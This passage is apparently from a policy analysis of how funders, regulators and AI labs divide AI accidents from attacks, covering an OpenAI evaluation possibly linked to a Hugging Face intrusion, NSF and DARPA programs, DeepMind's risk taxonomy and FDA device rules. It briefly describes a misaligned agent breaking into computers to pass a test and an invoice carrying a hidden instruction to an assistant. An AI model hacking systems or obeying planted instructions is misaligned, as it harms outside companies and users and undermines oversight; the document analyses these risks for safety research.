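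Hugging Face closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing whether a criminal, a government or a misaligned model was behind the intrusion. The cause hardly mattered to its response in the first days, but it was important to OpenAI because a company about to restart an evaluation needs to know whether that evaluation is the source of the intrusion.

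The outside reviews were divided in the same way as the two fields. OpenAI (2026) says that CrowdStrike, a security company, helped it check what the models had done in the affected networks. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, assessed the models' behavior, and METR's report explicitly excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its investigation. The decisions to let the runs continue fall under neither subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report includes almost none of its employees' reasoning, so readers learn that staff let the June run continue but not why.

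OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and evaluation. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have also opened inquiries, and they can ask for records the public has not seen. The messages from late May and June 27 would be the most informative. If the people who saw the warning signs never considered telling the security leaders, the classification probably mattered. If they told those leaders, or kept quiet because a pause would have been unwelcome, the causes lie in how the company was run.

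## Risk categories, research funding and regulation

OpenAI responded differently to two episodes in the same summer partly because it had classified them differently. Funding agencies and regulators also classify risks, usually before anything has gone wrong. An agency has to decide which research problems to fund, and a regulator has to decide which dangers manufacturers must guard against. The documents they produce are useful evidence about the division between accidents and attacks because they show which risks the agency or regulator chose to exclude.

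### Two funding programs with opposite exclusions

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited universities and other nonprofit organizations to propose ways of making learned systems safe. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. NSF wanted systems that stay safe in extreme events and unfamiliar surroundings. Its examples of undesirable behavior included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is misgeneralization. But it excluded research on securing these systems against adversaries, without giving a reason.

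Four years earlier, the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made nearly the opposite choice. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) asked for defenses against people who manipulate a model's inputs or training data. It excluded "general noise robustness", meaning resistance to random disturbances, because an attacker may reliably produce an input that would almost never occur by chance.

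| | NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | DARPA's GARD |
|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | February 2023 | February 2019 |
| Planned length | Two rounds of grants, each lasting up to four years | Four years |
| Main concern | Unsafe behavior in unpredictable conditions | Deliberate deception of a model |
| Excluded | Securing systems against adversaries | General resistance to noise |
| Examples of results or projects | Monitors and backup controllers for robots | Public tools for testing defenses against attacks |

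The two programs were of similar size at the start. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $6.1 million for GARD in fiscal 2019 and a planned $17.2 million for 2020. The Pentagon requested $10 million for 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the program was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The agreement with GARD's university team at Maryland grew from $186,000 to about $3.1 million, according to the contract database HigherGov. Another team, led by Intel with Georgia Tech, had a four-year, multimillion-dollar project.

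DARPA's reason for excluding noise is sound as far as it goes, since Ford and colleagues' calculation showed that making errors from noise much rarer hardly hinders an attacker. But DARPA also wanted advanced systems to withstand the disturbances they meet in real-world operation, and its main measure of success did not test for this. It scored each defense by how much of the lost accuracy it restored:

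$$\text{score} = \frac{M - P}{N - P}$$

Here N is the accuracy of an undefended system when nobody attacks it, P is its accuracy under attack, and M is the accuracy of the defended system under the same attack. If these are 90, 10 and 50 percent, the score is (50 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.5. The target score for images rose from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.95 in the last.

The formula gives the same score to two defenses that are both 50 percent accurate under attack, even if one is right 60 percent of the time in fog and the other only 30 percent. It also leaves out the defended system's accuracy on ordinary pictures. DARPA planned to consider other measures, such as the amount of computation required, and let teams suggest more, but its own list did not include accuracy under natural corruption. Teams could still test their defenses in fog, but the scoring gave them little reason to do so.

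NSF's exclusion of attackers had less effect on the defenses themselves. In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects (Mallon, December 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). Researchers in Illinois and South Carolina proposed a "Data-enabled Simplex", a new version of the backup-controller architecture, and a Princeton team proposed a monitor that watches a robot's actions and intervenes when necessary. Like other robot safety filters, both could also stop an intruder's commands, so the program can still fund defenses that work against attackers.

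NSF even funded a University of Virginia project that uses an artificial adversary to find rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails. The project then improves the software so that the failure does not recur. The adversary is a testing tool, like the one that chose mazes for the cheese-seeking mouse. But NSF excluded research on stopping a real person from creating such situations on purpose.

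Reasonable exclusions in both programs would have made work like the KataGo study hard to fund under either one. The study's central method was to train a new opponent against each defended program, which counts as security research. GARD covered security, but DARPA barred its teams from developing new attacks for their own research, so they had to use published ones. GARD's testing team was to add new attacks as other researchers published them, but these would not necessarily reveal a weakness specific to a new defense, and they would not have done so for the Go programs. The two calls for proposals were four years apart, so nobody could have sent the same proposal to both, and the Go researchers did their work anyway.

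Both agencies also funded work on the other cause. DARPA (2017) had already started Assured Autonomy, a program on the safety of vehicles and drones that learn. NSF ran a separate cybersecurity program, and one later NSF award supports work on the security of machines that use safe reinforcement learning, because these "remain vulnerable to attacks". Another NSF award addresses failures under distribution shift that adversaries make worse. The exclusions may therefore have been meant to divide work between programs. The agencies' vocabulary did not always follow the boundary between accidents and attacks either. DARPA (2019) called attacks on learned models an "acute safety challenge" when it announced GARD.

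Researchers who study accidents and those who study attacks have each thought that the other problem was getting more attention. Hendrycks and Dietterich complained in 2019 that "robustness" had come to mean resistance to attacks. DARPA later started SABER, a program on attacks against military AI. Its announcement, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *DARPA BAA*, describes significant work on natural distribution shift before turning to manipulation. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* explains that researchers had mostly tested attacks under controlled conditions, and that the risks to systems in the field were still largely unknown. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026 to develop ways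 of assessing these risks.

### Google DeepMind's four kinds of risk

AI companies also decide which risks their researchers should focus on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match skilled people across a wide range of tasks. It defines severe harm as incidents that significantly harm humanity. The paper sorts risks by which defenses might work, which depends largely on who, if anyone, is the adversary.

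| Kind of risk | How the harm happens | Adversary | Covered in detail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI system to do harm | The user | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly acts against its developer's intent | The AI system | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | None | No |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or systems interact badly | No single one | No |

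This boundary differs from the one between accidents and attacks. Misalignment is an accident in the sense that no person intended the harm, but Shah and colleagues treat the system itself as an adversary. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct. An agent that breaks into another company's computers to pass a test would probably count as misaligned, while one that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs repair has made a mistake.

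Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because many of them need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily supply. They leave out mistakes because standard safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary. They expect it to work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones, and point out that severe harm from human mistakes is already extremely unlikely, though they acknowledge that this is partly because they set such a high bar for severe harm. They list four ways to reduce mistakes: make the system more capable, keep it out of situations with extreme stakes, release it in stages, and use "shields" that check whether its actions are safe.

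The high bar makes the argument hard to refute with ordinary incidents. An agent that deletes a company's database seriously harms that company but not humanity. The comparison with human mistakes is weaker, because people seldom all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 20 human operators each overload a power line on 1 day in 1,000, and the grid can survive two overloads on the same day but not three. If their mistakes are independent, three or more will coincide about once in 2,400 years. Then suppose copies of one model replace all 20 operators, and the model misjudges the lines only on unusually hot days. Each copy still makes a mistake on 1 day in 1,000, but they all make it on the same day, so the grid fails about every three years.

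Safety engineers call this problem common-cause failure. Their standard practice of using different designs side by side can reduce it if developers apply it. But companies don't always follow even the familiar advice to keep a backup out of reach, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

An attacker who knew about the hot-day mistake could trigger it on any day by sending the model false temperature readings. The model would still not know that it was doing harm, so this would be a mistake under Shah and colleagues' definition. But their reason for setting mistakes aside holds only if there is no adversary. The invoice with a hidden instruction is equally hard to classify, because neither Maya, the user, nor her assistant is the adversary. Maya wants nothing harmful, and the assistant may not know that the account belongs to a thief.

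Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap and do not cover everything. For mixed cases, they suggest combining the defenses from each area, and they leave open whether some combinations need defenses of their own. This is a sensible start, but it works only if someone recognizes the case as mixed. A team responsible for misuse would look for hostile users and a team responsible for mistakes would test under ordinary conditions, so neither would necessarily look for an outsider who exploits a mistake through an honest user.

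The paper does combine the two traditions in its second line of defense against misalignment. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. These measures would also reduce the damage from some mistakes.

### Medical devices before and after cybersecurity rules

US medical device rules allow a rough before-and-after comparison because those aimed at accidents came long before those aimed at attacks. Since 1976, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required reasonable assurance that devices are safe and effective. In the 1990s, it added requirements for manufacturers to validate software and, where appropriate, analyze risks during design. None of these requirements explicitly excluded attacks.

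In 2008 academic researchers used radio equipment to reprogram an implantable heart defibrillator in a laboratory and turned off its treatments. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on the FDA's 2001 and 2006 reviews of two devices with known vulnerabilities. It found that the FDA had considered unintentional threats to information security but not intentional ones. The FDA explained that until recently it had not considered deliberate attacks a realistic possibility.

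This is unusually direct evidence that an organization responsible for safety planned for accidents but not attacks. The FDA's explanation was that it thought attacks unlikely, as the designers of cars and robots also did. The explanation does not suggest that the FDA had left the problem to a security agency. It became much weaker once researchers had reprogrammed a defibrillator by radio.

In October 2014 the FDA published nonbinding guidance that asked manufacturers to identify threats, restrict access to devices and describe these precautions when they applied to sell a product. Ariel Stern and colleagues (2019) looked for the guidance's effects in the FDA's public summaries of devices that contained software. In the decade beginning in 2002, an average of 1.4 percent of the summaries discussed cybersecurity. The figure rose by only about four percentage points, to 5.5 percent, in 2015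 and 2016. Summaries omit much of what manufacturers submit, so the share of submissions that discussed cybersecurity was probably higher in both periods.

Some manufacturers also repaired devices already in use. In August 2017, Abbott released new software for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States that required any device trying to communicate with a pacemaker to have authorization. Nobody had reported an attack that harmed a patient. Based on earlier updates, Abbott put the chance that the update would cause a complete loss of function at 0.003 percent, which would have meant about 14 failures if all 465,000 patients had received it.

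A doctor might advise against a pacemaker security update after considering only past accidents, but recommend it if they expect attacks. The advice also depends on the patient, because even a brief failure is much more dangerous for someone whose heart can't beat without the pacemaker. This is a good reason for the same people to assess both risks, since a security team that counted only the vulnerable pacemakers would have missed the main argument for waiting, which is that the update could cause a failure.

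In 2019 Medtronic recalled older insulin pumps because someone nearby could change their settings by radio. The company had no adequate way to update the pumps, so patients had to replace them to remove the risk. Considering attackers earlier would probably have been cheaper.

Congress made some cybersecurity measures for medical devices mandatory in December 2022. Manufacturers that apply to sell a new internet-capable device now need a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, a process for supplying updates and a list of the device's software components. The requirements took effect in March 2023, and that October the FDA began refusing applications that lacked this information. Manufacturers of new connected devices must therefore plan for attacks, but hospitals can still use many older devices that never met these requirements.

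The comparison suggests that general safety rules did not lead regulators or manufacturers to deal with attackers, and that explicit rules did more. The comparison isn't controlled, because more devices went online and researchers demonstrated more attacks over the same years. Some manufacturers might have improved security without any guidance. But Congress would have had less reason to act if the voluntary approach had worked well.

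### A new name for the UK institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which appeared to shift its focus from accidents to attacks. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

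The institute had also studied deliberate harm under its old name. When the government founded it in November 2023, its subjects included the security of AI systems, effects on society, the loss of human control, and capabilities that could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said when it was renamed that it had focused on security from the start.

The institute also continued its work on unintended harm. The research agenda it published in May 2025 included alignment and methods for controlling systems that might be misaligned. In July it announced the Alignment Project, which offered £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. This suggests that the new name did not mean less research on misalignment.

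The clearest change concerned bias. In 2023 the government listed bias and misinformation among the risks the institute would explore, but in 2025 it ruled out a focus on bias. The renaming therefore provides little evidence about whether a government with one institute will neglect accidents or attacks, but it illustrates how a new label can help narrow an organization's work in other ways.

### Measuring the distance between researchers

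*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, measures a similar division between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of fairness, accountability and AI's effects on society, by looking at who has written papers with whom. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed.

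Their main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to work with others like themselves:

$$\text{homophily} = \frac{\text{ties within a camp}}{\text{ties within a camp} + \text{ties between camps}}$$

Among authors with at least two papers, homophily was 83.1 percent. It would be roughly 50 percent if the camps made no difference to whom people worked with, because the two groups are similar in size. Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the labels at random and rewired the network to check that the result was not a coincidence. A few people linked the two camps, and removing the 400 best-connected authors from the network raised homophily to 90.7 percent.

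The headline figure probably makes the separation look greater than it is. Roytburg and Miller also report separate figures for safety specialists (73.5 percent) and ethics specialists (68.2 percent). These fit the overall figure exactly if the calculation leaves out everyone who had worked on both subjects. It may be more accurate to say that specialists mostly work with others in their own field, but that 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects and so were not specialists in this sense.

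Roytburg and Miller's study can't show how separate safety researchers are from security researchers, because it treats AI security as a related field that adapts safety's concerns to present-day systems, not as a distinct group. Some people in the field do appear to see a division. Qi and colleagues mention a 2021 workshop whose organizers noted that the communities differed and called for them to collaborate, though this doesn't establish how little they were collaborating.

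The same method could provide an answer, with some changes. Keywords would work badly because "adversarial" may refer to an attacker or to a way of finding accidents, as in the Virginia traffic project. Readers would instead have to sort papers by whether the harm they address is deliberate. Citations would also matter more. Roytburg and Miller preferred joint authorship because citations are a noisy sign of influence, but an engineer can adopt a defense without meeting its inventor.

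An even more direct approach would be to count how many of several hundred papers proposing defenses test them against both accidents and attacks. Researchers could compare papers from before and after a funding program such as GARD, along with similar papers it didn't fund. If the funded teams tested for accidents less often than the others, the exclusion probably mattered. If both groups rarely did, the cause would be something else.

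Funding can also influence which researchers meet. NSF wanted its program to create a research community, and in February 2025 a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania brought its grantees together with other people who study AI safety, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025). People who meet this way may later write papers together. If the program that pays for the meetings excludes work on adversaries, security specialists have less reason to attend.

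### One program or two

There are good arguments for treating accidents and attacks separately. A long record of accidents helps to predict future ones, but past attacks are a less reliable guide because attackers change their methods once a defense is in place. Qi and colleagues add that the two fields need different skills. Safety work often requires understanding how a system affects the people around it, while security work requires practice in thinking like an attacker. An agency that funded both through one program would need reviewers who could judge both, or it might fund weak proposals in the field its reviewers knew less well.

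Liability is another reason to treat accidents and attacks separately. Someone hurt by a faulty machine can often make a claim against its manufacturer. If a criminal caused the fault, a court may also have to decide whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the crime and what protection would have been reasonable. A company that handled accidents and attacks the same way might keep the wrong records or promise customers protection it can't provide.

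When work on accidents and work on attacks share a budget, one can also crowd out the other. A frightening attack can draw money away from dull but frequent accidents, and a company with no known attackers may spend everything on accidents. Separate budgets protect the funding for each. If a program states in writing what it excludes, other funders can at least see what is missing, whereas a program that promises to cover both may neglect one without anyone noticing.

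Nuclear power has long kept safety and security apart. Qi and colleagues recount that negotiators dealt with the two separately, and that the laws and information-sharing rules for each developed differently. Yet the International Atomic Energy Agency has recently suggested that the two communities would benefit from working together more, even though the field has good reasons for separation.

Different definitions of "AI safety" can lead people to misunderstand one another. Qi and colleagues imagine a case in which academics call for "AI safety" regulation, assuming that it includes security, but policymakers use the narrower meaning and write rules that omit attacks, and neither group notices the omission until the rules are in force. The FDA's early reviews are a real example of a safety process that omitted deliberate threats, though for a different reason.

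The division also splits some of the problems that most need attention. A fault that an adversary can trigger depends partly on how the model generalizes and partly on who can reach the model. NSF would have funded research on the first part and DARPA some research on the second. A team that wanted to find out whether better generalization also stops attackers would have had to present its work as one or the other. Similarly, a program that counts only accidents or only attacks undervalues backup controllers and limits on permissions, which help against both.

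These drawbacks are a stronger argument against testing only for accidents or only for attacks than against separate programs. Qi and colleagues want to keep the two sets of aims distinct and have risk managers cover both. A funding agency could cover both without merging its budgets by asking applicants to report how a defense built for accidents performs against attacks, and vice versa. A security program could require every team to test its defense on corrupted inputs, as Ford and colleagues recommended for image classifiers. A thorough attack takes more work, so a safety program might require one only for systems that outsiders can reach, and ask the other teams to state that they have not tested against attackers.
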